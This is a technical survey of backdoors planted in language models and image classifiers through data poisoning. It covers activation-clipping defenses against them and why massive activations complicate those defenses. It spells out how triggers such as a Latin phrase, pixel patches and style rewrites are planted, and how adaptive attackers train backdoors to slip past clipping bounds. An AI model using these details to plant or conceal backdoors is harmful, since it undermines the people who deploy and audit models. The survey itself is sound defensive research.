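# Massive activations and outlier features as obstacles to clipping backdoors out of language models

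## Backdoors, hidden states and the idea of clipping

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Many attackers add training examples that pair the trigger with the behavior they want, and the model learns the pairing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that just 250 poisoned documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

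One family of backdoor defenses works on the activations inside a trained model and ignores the training data. These defenses assume that a trigger works by making some activations unusually large, so clipping them to a maximum value should disable the backdoor with little effect on the model's other behavior. This is harder in large language models because they also produce very large activations on ordinary text.

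### A backdoor that switches language

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, describe a family of open French-English language models that they built and planted with two harmless backdoors. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. For each trigger, the team prepared 25,600 samples of natural English text containing the Latin words, followed by a continuation in the target language. Each sample appeared once in a training run of trillions of tokens (words and word fragments).

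The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears. On 1,000 documents from outside the training data, the French trigger succeeded 91.2% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 98.9% in the one with 8 billion and 99.3% in the one with 24 billion. The trigger can also work when its three words are out of order. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested the five other orders on the 8-billion-parameter model, Gaperon-8B. Four succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, succeeded 69.8% of the time.

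Researchers like this kind of backdoor because it does no damage if it leaks, and because scoring whether the output is in French or English is much easier than scoring how harmful an answer is.

Clean accuracy has two meanings in this literature. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) defines it for classifiers as the share of trigger-free inputs that the model labels correctly. Souly and colleagues define it for a language-switching backdoor as the share of trigger-free generations in which the model does not switch language. They also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model does not switch when the input contains a phrase that looks similar to the trigger but is wrong.

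In the language-switching version, attack success rate and clean accuracy can't show whether a defense has damaged the model in other ways. A defense that left the model able to produce only English nonsense would bring the attack success rate to zero and keep clean accuracy perfect. Something close to this happens in practice. Kulumba and colleagues could eliminate the French switch by corrupting the hidden state at a single token position, but doing so also hindered the model's other abilities. Evaluating a defense of a generative model therefore also requires a measure of general quality. The usual one is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

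### One token's path through a decoder

Most current language models are decoders, networks that predict each token from the tokens before it. Gaperon-8B is a decoder that follows the design of Meta's Llama models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes that design in a way that makes it easy to follow a single token through the network.

Suppose an English prompt ends with the Latin trigger, three words that the tokenizer splits into nine tokens. We will follow the ninth, which is the last token in the prompt. The model looks it up in an embedding table and gets a list of 4,096 numbers. This list is the token's hidden state, written h. Each number is an activation, and each place in the list is a channel.

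The hidden state then passes through 32 layers. Every layer has two blocks, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which makes 64 blocks in all, and each of them updates the hidden state by the same rule:

h_next = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here F is the function the block computes. The block takes a rescaled copy of h as input and adds its output to the original h.

An attention block moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head turns every token's normalized hidden state into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then scores each token up to and including the current one by multiplying the current token's query with that token's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.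 The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Because the weights always add up to one, a head must always attend to at least one token.

Information about the first eight trigger tokens can reach the ninth only through attention. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention heads scattered across layers 3 to 7 combine this information at the last position, and that no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

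The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It expands the normalized hidden state to a vector typically three or four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 4,096 channels.

Because every block only adds to the hidden state, the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and described it as a communication channel between layers. If an early block adds 300 to one channel of the hidden state, that channel stays near 300 unless later blocks subtract a comparable amount.

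After the last block, the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. When the backdoor is active, French tokens get the highest probabilities.

The remaining piece is the normalization. In a hidden state with d channels,

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

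where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is the same as dividing h by its root mean square. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of layer normalization, an older method that also subtracts the mean, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) it is now standard in models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Real models also multiply each channel by a learned scale, which Sun and colleagues leave out because the next weight matrix can absorb it.

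Two properties of the formula matter for clipping. Doubling every entry of h leaves the output unchanged, so a block receives only the proportions among channels. Also, before the learned scale is applied, no entry of the output can exceed √d, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 channels, while entries in the residual stream have no such limit.

### Clipping, worked on five numbers

To clip an activation a is to force it into a fixed range:

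clip(a) = min(max(a, low), high)

Clipping keeps activations between a lower and an upper bound by setting any value outside that range to the nearest bound. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) used only an upper bound, min{h, z}, because it dealt mainly with image classifiers whose activations cannot go below zero. Its premise was that poisoned training leaves a classifier with abnormally large activations. Hidden states in a language model can be positive or negative, so a defense for language models needs both bounds.

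If a hidden state has five channels with values (2, −1, 300, 1, −3) and the bounds are −10 and 10, clipping gives (2, −1, 10, 1, −3). Only the third value changes, so the repair looks small and local.

The next block, however, takes the normalized vector as its input. The original vector has a length of about 300, and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.015, −0.007, 2.236, 0.007, −0.022). The clipped vector has a length of about 10.7, and RMSNorm turns it into (0.417, −0.209, 2.085, 0.209, −0.626). The clipped channel falls only from 2.24 to 2.09, while the other four each grow 28-fold in magnitude. Clipping in the residual stream can therefore change a block's input more in the unclipped channels than in the clipped one.

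The effect of a clipping bound also depends on which values it applies to. If the defense had applied the same bounds to the normalized copy, they would have done nothing, because with five channels no normalized entry can exceed √5, about 2.24.

Much of what researchers know about limiting activations in language models comes from work on quantization, which stores numbers or computes with them in fewer bits to save memory and time. Quantization requires a limited range of values. A common 8-bit scheme divides each number by a scale s and rounds to a whole number between −127 and 127, with s chosen so that the largest value becomes 127. In the five-channel example, s is 300/127, or about 2.4. Because the entry of 300 takes up nearly the whole range, 1 and −1 both round to zero, while 2 and −3 become about 2.4 and −2.4 when multiplied back by s.

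An engineer can instead choose s to suit values up to 10. The small entries are then preserved almost exactly, but 300 is out of range, so a clamp (the same min-and-max operation as above) cuts it to 10. *SASQ* (2025) describes such a clamp as the step that keeps values inside the integer range. Quantization engineers therefore face the defender's problem even without an attacker, and their experiments are evidence about how much clipping harms a model.

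### The argument to be tested

The case against clipping backdoors out of language models runs as follows.

1. Language models produce very large activations on ordinary text (natural outliers).
2. They depend on these activations to work.
3. A trigger need not produce anything larger.
4. So a bound loose enough to spare the natural outliers lets the trigger through, and a bound tight enough to stop the trigger damages the model.

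There is good recent evidence that natural outliers are widespread. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found massive activations in 20 of 24 open models. These are single values above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of their hidden state. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) distinguishes such token-specific extremes from outliers that recur in a few channels across all tokens, which the wider literature calls outlier features.

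A model that produces large values does not necessarily need them, but *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) gives a reason for caution about clipping them. It reports results for BERT, an older model that classifies text rather than generating it. At full precision, BERT scored 89.66% on a two-way question-answering task. With 8-bit numbers and a range set at the 99.9th percentile of activation size, which clipped the most extreme values, it scored 50.54%, about what guessing would give. Kaliaperumal concludes that the clipped values carry information the task requires. The experiment does not quite establish this, because 8-bit rounding with the full range had already lowered accuracy to 54.33%, so a clean test would need to clip without rounding.

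The claim about triggers is the least settled of the three. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten attention heads that matter most for the Gaperon triggers with the ten that matter most when the model continues text already in French or German. The overlap, calculated as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. On their reading, a trigger takes over circuits the model already has, and a search for abnormal activations may find nothing. But the overlap doesn't measure the size of activations, and a trigger could in principle produce unusually large ones in ordinary heads. Language switching may also be a special case. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which relies on the same kind of backdoor, cautions that backdoors involving tool use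 or harmful instructions may route information through different positions in the text.

Large activations on ordinary text are a weaker obstacle to clipping if the defender sets a separate bound for each channel instead of one bound for the whole hidden state. Suppose a trigger pushes one channel to 20, while ordinary text never takes that channel past 2 but takes another to 300. A single bound high enough to preserve the 300 misses the trigger, but a bound of 2 on the first channel catches it. To show that per-channel clipping also fails, the argument must assume that the trigger pushes no channel past the values that channel reaches on ordinary text. A backdoor might meet even that condition, either by the attacker's design or by chance in training. For example, a shift of length 64 spread evenly over 4,096 channels moves each of them by only 1.

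The three premises are empirical and need to be examined separately, because the dilemma disappears if any of them is false. If large outliers did not occur naturally, or if the model did not depend on them, a tight bound would do little harm to the model. If triggers reliably produced larger values than ordinary text does, a loose bound would be enough to stop them.

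## How clipping defenses choose their bounds

A defender who clips activations must choose the bounds, usually without knowing the trigger. Published methods use a small set of clean examples and tighten each bound as far as they can while preserving the model's behavior on those examples. Both the idea and the reasoning behind it come from image classification.

### Why a trigger might produce large activations

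Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, started from the observation that a trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while ordinary image features vary. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and lighting, so a classifier has to learn features general enough to cover them all. In one of their attacks, by contrast, 500 training images carried the same small patch and the same false label. This repetition makes the network overfit, so it links the patch to the label more strongly than correct labeling requires. On this account, neurons that support the attacker's label then respond to the patch with abnormally large activations, which outweigh the evidence for the true class.

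A short derivation supports the argument. A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Suppose that each logit is a simple weighted sum of the input, w_c · x for class c, and that after training every training image has a margin of at least τ for its label. For a clean image x from class s, this means

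w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ τ

where t is the class the attacker wants. The poisoned copy of the image, with the trigger v added and the label changed to t, must satisfy

w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities removes the image and leaves

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ

So the trigger alone has to contribute at least 2τ, with τ to cancel the image's evidence for the true class and τ to give the false class an equal lead.

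This result is about margins, but a clipping defense requires one about single activations. The sum w_t · v − w_s · v runs over every coordinate of the input, so it can reach 2τ through many small contributions or a few large ones. In a deeper network, a bound on each neuron would limit only the large contributions.

Overfitting can also occur without a backdoor attack. Wang and colleagues found that their MM-BD detector, which looks for classes with unusually large margins, raised false alarms on clean models trained on severely imbalanced data. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) later used activation bounds to improve unattacked classifiers that had overfitted through class imbalance or excessive training. Such overfitting is more of a problem for detection than for clipping, because limiting the large activations may improve an image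 classifier even when it has no backdoor.

### One ceiling per neuron

The MM-BD paper also contains the first of these clipping methods, MMBM (maximum-margin backdoor mitigation). It applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A ReLU's output has no upper bound, so MMBM adds one. In a convolutional layer, which applies each filter at every position in the image, all the neurons of one filter share an upper bound.

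To find the ceilings, the defender minimizes

mean[(f̄_c(x) − f_c(x))²] + λ · Σ ‖z_l‖

Here f_c(x) is the original network's logit for class c, f̄_c(x) is the same logit after clipping, and z_l is the list of ceilings in layer l. The mean is over the clean images and all classes. The first term keeps the clipped network's logits on clean images close to the original ones, and the second penalizes high ceilings. The ceilings start so high that they clip nothing, and gradient descent lowers them. The weight λ rises while the clipped network labels enough of the clean images correctly (95% in the experiments) and falls otherwise. Only three layers, all near the input, had ceilings in the experiments.

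MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping) is the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Improved Activation Clipping*. It keeps the first term and replaces the second. Low ceilings were only a means of stopping the trigger from winning by a huge margin, so MMAC penalizes the margin itself:

mean[(f̄_c(x) − f_c(x))²] + λ · mean over c of max_x [f̄_c(x) − max_{k≠c} f̄_k(x)]

The inner maximum asks how confident the clipped network can become in class c on any image at all. The procedure runs as follows.

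1. Give every ReLU a ceiling, initially 1.
2. For each class, take several random images and alter their pixels by gradient ascent until the clipped network's margin for that class stops growing. These synthetic images stand in for the unknown trigger.
3. Holding the images fixed, adjust the ceilings by gradient descent, so that the margins shrink while the logits on clean images stay close to their original values.
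4. Adjust λ by the same accuracy rule, and make new synthetic images every few rounds.

None of the network's weights change. The search for margins makes MMAC slower than MMBM. For an 18-layer network, MMAC takes about 274 seconds and MMBM takes about 25.

An extension called MMDF runs both the original and the clipped network on each input. It measures how much clipping lowers the margin of the class the original network chose, and flags inputs whose drop would be very unlikely for a clean image (a p-value below 0.005). The defender can then reject a flagged input or use the clipped network's top class other than the original network's choice.

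### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested all three methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, and gave the defender 50 clean images per class. The table shows average attack success rates in percent, and its last row shows the accuracy of unattacked networks.

| Trigger | No defense | MMBM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (a 3×3 patch of random pixels) | 99.41 | 1.49 | 2.21 | 0.09 |
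| The same patch, blended in at 20% strength | 95.08 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 1.24 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 96.25 | 9.85 | 4.24 | 2.66 |
| A different trigger for each image | 94.26 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 3.37 |
| Poisoned images that keep their true labels | 94.13 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| Chessboard | 99.26 | 81.77 | 26.19 | 0.45 |
| Clean accuracy without an attack | 91.41 | 88.70 | 87.47 | 88.99 |

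The premise holds well for most triggers. MMAC lowers clean accuracy by about four points, and this loss affects every user because the defender applies the method without knowing whether the network contains a backdoor.

The chessboard pattern is the exception. It brightens one of every two neighboring pixels by 3 parts in 255, too faint for a person to notice. MMAC brought the attack's average success rate down to 26.19%, but with a standard deviation of 36.49 points. Since a success rate can't fall below zero, a spread that wide suggests clipping nearly removed the backdoor from some networks and left it mostly working in others.

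To find the reason, Wang and colleagues plotted the largest activation of each filter on clean and on triggered images. The BadNet patch raised these values much more than the chessboard pattern, which pushed them only just above the clean ones. The MM-BD paper suggests that the chessboard is too faint to move any one neuron far, so the network learns to respond to it with moderate changes in many neurons. To check this, the team computed the ceilings again, using triggered images with the attacker's label in place of clean images. These new ceilings show how large the activations must be for the trigger to work. For BadNet, some of them were well above the clean ceilings, while for the chessboard the two sets were much closer together.

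Yet the detector in the same paper, which uses only margins, correctly identified 87% to 90% of the chessboard networks on CIFAR-10. These networks had overfitted to the trigger, and their margins were abnormally large. The theory failed in its next step, that a large margin implies large individual activations. This is direct evidence, though only from image classifiers, that a backdoor can work while producing little that a bound on single neurons would clip.

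More clean data helped MMBM a little. With 20 images per class, it hardly changed the chessboard's success rate, but with 500 it reduced the rate to about 54%. Under MMDF the rate was 0.45%, partly because MMDF never assigns a flagged input to the attacker's class. MMDF assigned only 67.35% of chessboard images to their true class.

### Attackers who know about the bounds

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls the training and knows the defense. This attacker alternates between computing the ceilings and retraining the network with a penalty on any triggered activation that exceeds them. With the BadNet patch and the heaviest penalty, the attack succeeded 53.08% of the time against MMAC but only 2.28% of the time against MMDF. The retrained network's clean accuracy fell to 77.77% even before clipping. Wang and colleagues see this as a point in the defense's favor, because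 a user might well reject such an inaccurate model.

That is fair for an attacker committed to a conspicuous patch, but one who picks a faint pattern spread over the whole image avoids that disadvantage. The chessboard networks had 91.26% clean accuracy, almost the same as unattacked networks, and the attacker only needed to poison the data.

Another of their experiments is relevant to language models, whose hidden states take both positive and negative values. When the team replaced the ReLUs with LeakyReLUs, which let some of each negative input through, the BadNet trigger produced large positive and negative values. Learning a lower bound as well as an upper bound for each neuron cut the attack success rate from 99.98% to 4.77%, so negative activations do not by themselves prevent clipping from working.

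*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) addresses the case where a defender has no clean images. The method selects the images in the poisoned training set that the poisoned network fits best, treats them as clean, computes ceilings with the MMBM objective, and then retrains only the network's final layer. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNet, clipping alone reduced attack success from 93.79% to 28.13%, and retraining reduced it to 6.62%. In the same comparison, MMBM with clean data reached only 28.07%, compared with 1.49% in the table above. Network design and poisoning rate can evidently have a large effect on how well clipping works.

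### BadActs: an interval for every neuron in BERT

Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to text in *BadActs*. They trained BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model, as a classifier on four datasets: positive and negative reviews (SST-2 and Yelp), toxic and harmless posts (HSOL), and news stories sorted by topic (AG News). They poisoned 20% of the training data with one of four triggers. Two inserted either rare strings such as "cf" or a fixed sentence about a 3D movie. The other two rewrote the whole text in a particular sentence structure or the style of the Bible.

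The neurons in this method are the output channels of BERT's layers. Yi and colleagues observed that a trigger shifts the values of some neurons and leaves others almost unchanged. They therefore treat an activation as abnormal when it lies outside the neuron's usual range, regardless of its absolute size.

The defense has a detection step and a clipping step. The detection step records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation over a set of clean texts, and counts a new activation as normal if it falls between μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ. If clean activations follow a bell curve, 99.7% of them fall in this range. A text's score is the share of its activations that are normal, so a low score is suspicious. BERT-base has 12 layers of 768 channels, or 9,216 neurons if each channel in each layer counts as one. A clean text would have about 25 activations out of range by chance and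 a score of 0.997. If a trigger pushed 500 out of range, the score would fall to 0.946.

With bounds set at three standard deviations, BadActs detected triggered texts with an average AUROC of 95.80%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered text is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The result changed little with other bounds, rising to 96.09% at four standard deviations and falling to 94.02% at two.

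Only texts with suspicious scores go on to the clipping step. The threshold is deliberately generous, and about 20% of clean texts fall below it too. Each neuron has a learned lower bound and a learned upper bound, which minimize

mean[(ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x))²] + λ · Σ ‖up_l − low_l‖

The first term is the same as before, with g for the original logits and ḡ for the clipped ones, but the penalty now applies to the width of the interval. MMBM pulls every upper bound toward zero, whereas BadActs can leave the interval wherever the neuron's clean values lie. For example, a neuron whose values are always between 4 and 5 on clean text can keep a narrow interval in that range.

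Across the sixteen combinations of dataset and trigger, the defense reduced attack success rates from between 86% and 100% to an average of 23.90%. Two earlier defenses that delete suspicious words from the text left average success rates above 70%. Accuracy on clean text was 93.10% with the defense, against 94.28% for unattacked models.

The loss of accuracy is small largely because the detector exempts most clean texts from clipping. When Yi and colleagues switched it off and applied the tight bounds to every input, BERT's average clean accuracy fell to 90.71%, while attack success was only slightly lower, at 22.31%. The loss was greater on SST-2, where clean accuracy ranged from 82% to 86%, compared with 90% to 92% for unattacked models.

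Style triggers were hardest to remove. After the defense, attacks using the Bible style still succeeded 57.68% of the time on SST-2 and 47.30% on HSOL, compared with 18.86% and 6.19% for rare words. Some of these style attacks would succeed without a backdoor, because rewriting a text such as a hateful post in Biblical prose can change what it expresses. Unattacked models misclassified about 34% of the rewritten HSOL texts and about 20% of those from SST-2, so most of the 57.68% on SST-2 reflects a backdoor that survived clipping.

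Yi and colleagues ran an adaptive test on SST-2, in which the attacker adds a heavy training penalty on the distance between the activations of triggered and clean texts. With every input clipped, the share of triggered texts that the model labeled correctly fell from 81.14% to 75.00% for rare words, from 46.27% to 38.38% for the Bible style, and from 57.24% to 43.64% for the sentence structure. They call the defense resistant, which seems generous for the sentence structure, since 43.64% accuracy on a two-class task means that the attack now succeeds more than half the time. They also found that the penalty brought triggered texts much closer to clean ones overall but left certain neurons far out of range. An attacker who penalized only the excess over each neuron's bounds, as in the test of MMAC, would target exactly those neurons. *BadActs* does not report such a test.

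### From classifiers to generative models

An independent rerun had worse results. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied the BadActs clipping step to BERT on SST-2. Clipping lowered clean accuracy from about 90% to 77% and left attack success at about 45%, averaged over the same four kinds of trigger. Yi and colleagues had reported clean accuracy of about 89% and attack success of about 39% on that dataset.

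Hu and colleagues also ran the three-sigma detector, without clipping, on two decoders of about 3 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. On the LLaMA model, the detector's AUROC on SST-2 was between 88% and 98%, depending on the trigger. But with the threshold set to flag only about 5% of clean texts, it missed 83% of the texts with rare-word triggers and 87% of those with the trigger sentence. It missed only 9% of the Bible-style texts, whose trigger had been the hardest for BadActs in BERT. So a modern decoder's activations do carry some sign of a trigger, but it is often too weak to detect with a strict threshold. Both models were still used as classifiers, choosing one label for each text.

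All these methods rely on labels. MMAC needs a margin for each class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but a language model chooses among many thousands of possible next tokens, and a backdoor such as a switch to French affects a whole passage. The search for synthetic images also depends on changing pixels smoothly, which has no direct counterpart for words. The MM-BD paper notes that gradient search may work poorly on natural language and suggests trying genetic algorithms. BadActs avoids the margin search but still counts correct labels to decide how far to tighten its intervals. A version for generative models could perhaps preserve next-token logits and check quality with perplexity.

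The defender must also have clean data that represents normal use. Fifty images per class may be enough for an image classifier with ten classes, but a general-purpose language model handles code, poetry and dozens of human languages. A bound computed on too narrow a sample would clip activations necessary for processing some legitimate text. PAD-FT doesn't require a separate clean set, but it does require access to the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model seldom has.

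Finally, the methods work best when each neuron's clean activations fall within a narrow range, because a tight interval can then exclude triggered values while clipping few clean ones. The three-sigma rule assumes such a range by treating the activations as normally distributed, but natural outliers make that assumption doubtful for large language models.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested MMAC-style or BadActs-style bounds on a language model that generates text. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) gives one reason existing defenses are hard to transfer to decoders: triggers work differently in classification and in open-ended generation.

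The most similar method comes from *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026). It uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers reset suspicious features to reference values. This kept attack success at or below 10.8% in most settings where the attacker had falsified labels, and at or below 15.4% in most settings where the labels were true, with little loss on clean tasks. The method adjusts the autoencoders' features but doesn't limit the size of the model's own activations. The researchers also found the suspicious features by comparing a clean model with a poisoned one, on inputs with and without the trigger. A defender who has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model can't make that comparison.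 Two of the three datasets were again classification tasks.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights instead of bounding its activations. It treats a backdoor as a direction in the space of hidden states and removes the trigger's effect along that direction. Its tests include generative backdoors that steer the sentiment of a model's answers.

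## Massive activations and how they arise

Many large language models produce massive activations on almost any input, even simple text like "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." At one or two tokens, a couple of channels have values thousands of times larger than a typical activation.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activations" for values whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the layer's median over all input tokens. Tokens with such values are called spike tokens, and the channels where they occur are called spike channels.

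### The pattern in LLaMA2-7B

The paper's main example is LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 channels. For a short sentence, each layer outputs about 40,000 activations. At a middle layer, their median magnitude is about 0.2, and 99% of them have magnitudes below about 1.1. The four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

These values consistently appear in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. A text with no period or newline has only two of them, both at the first token.

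Their sizes hardly depend on the text either. Over 100 passages in LLaMA2-7B, the largest value averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both deviations are about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, compared with about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. Ordinary activations vary far more. At the top-1% mark in LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation is about four times the mean.

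Channel 1415 has two separate groups of values, one near zero at almost every token and one far from zero at one or two tokens. A mean and standard deviation describe such a channel badly. An interval that covers both groups also includes the wide gap between them, where ordinary text produces almost no values.

### Positions and sizes in other models

Massive activations appear in different channels and at different tokens from model to model, as Sun, Chen and colleagues found in three of the models they examined.

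| Model | Spike channels | Spike tokens | Largest magnitude | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

GPT-2 resembles LLaMA2-13B, while Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B resemble Mixtral. In LLaMA2-70B, a number in a date can also be a spike token.

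Larger models don't necessarily have larger massive activations. LLaMA2-70B has activations above 15,000, but *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports one of 17,536 at the first token of Pythia-410M, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. A defender therefore can't reuse one model's clipping bound on another.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, looked for exceptions in a wider range of models. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. In Falcon-7B and two of Google's Gemma-3 models, ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" were spike tokens. Some Gemma-3 values were too large for the 16-bit number format float16, which can't represent values of 65,536 or more.

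Three older Gemma models had massive activations only when the input began with the BOS token, a marker that many tokenizers place at the start of a text. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports a related effect in Mistral-7B. In its example sentence, the massive activation was at the first period, but it moved to the BOS token when that token was added at the start. When the BOS token was inserted after the period instead, both tokens had massive activations.

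A defender who set clipping bounds for a Gemma model from clean examples without the BOS token would record no massive activations and then clip them in normal use. Comparing triggered text with clean text can also mislead. In LLaMA2-7B, a trigger sentence that contains the text's first period could add an activation spike of several hundred even if the model had no backdoor.

Sun, Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions leaves the values and positions of its massive activations largely unchanged. The one exception they report is in Mixtral, where newlines stop being spike tokens. A defender who downloads a fine-tuned model can therefore expect much the same outliers as in the original.

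### Rise, plateau and fall

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a March 2026 paper by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, traces massive activations through the layers of a model. At first, a spike token's hidden state is no larger than any other token's. Then one or two early blocks, which the paper calls step-up blocks, output extreme values in the spike channels, and the residual stream carries these values forward. Later blocks also write to the spike channels, but usually add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, one or more step-down blocks output values of about the same size as the extreme ones but with the opposite sign, which returns the hidden state to a normal size.

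The table gives the positions of these blocks. Each layer has two blocks, an odd-numbered attention block and an even-numbered feed-forward block. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
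| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 creates the massive activations and the feed-forward block of layer 31 removes them. The hidden states between those layers contain them, so a defense that clips there has to handle them. If Gaperon-8B follows the same pattern as other Llama-type models, they are also present in layers 3 to 7, where Kulumba and colleagues found attention heads gathering the trigger's words.

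Other teams mostly agree on where spikes begin. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the start in layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, which matches the table. In Qwen3-4B, spikes began in the same layer for inputs of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens, across mathematics, logic and open-ended writing tasks.

Not all models show the sharp rise and flat plateau. Owen and colleagues describe models such as Phi-2, where the values build up over many layers, and several Gemma models, where they keep growing with depth. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that replace most full attention layers with linear attention, which needs less compute. When full attention layers are rare, activations at the first token and the first period show isolated peaks just before each full attention layer.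 As full attention layers become more frequent, these peaks merge into the plateau.

### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

A step-up block receives a normalized hidden state, in which no entry can exceed √d before the learned scale is applied, and outputs values in the thousands. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use the algebra of the feed-forward block to explain how this happens.

In Llama-type models this block has three weight matrices. The gate matrix and the up matrix each expand the normalized hidden state x into a longer list of numbers. The block applies a function called SiLU to the gate's list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses the down matrix to turn the products back into channels. If g_i and u_i are the i-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and D_ki is an entry of the down matrix, the output in channel k is

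y_k = Σ_i D_ki · SiLU(g_i · x) · (u_i · x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). This function is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative.

The derivation assumes that for spike tokens SiLU changes almost nothing, so that z can take its place:

y_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki · (g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀ U_k x, with U_k = Σ_i D_ki g_i u_iᵀ

The input now appears twice in every term, so the output is quadratic in x. Only the symmetric part of U_k, which is S_k = (U_k + U_kᵀ)/2, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions s_j (its eigenvectors), each with its own gain λ_j (its eigenvalue), and

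xᵀ S_k x = Σ_j λ_j (s_j · x)²

In the spike channels of LLaMA2-7B, one gain is far larger than all the others. Keeping only that term, with its gain λ_k and its direction s, gives

y_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

RMSNorm has already set the length of x to √d. If θ is the angle between x and s, then s · x = √d · cos θ, and

y_k ≈ λ_k · d · cos² θ

The paper prints the last line as λ√d cos θ, which appears to have dropped a square. The square makes the block much more selective, because a tenfold difference in cosine becomes a hundredfold difference in output. With 4,096 channels, a token whose cosine with s is 0.5 gets an output of 1,024 times the gain, while a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets only about 10 times the gain.

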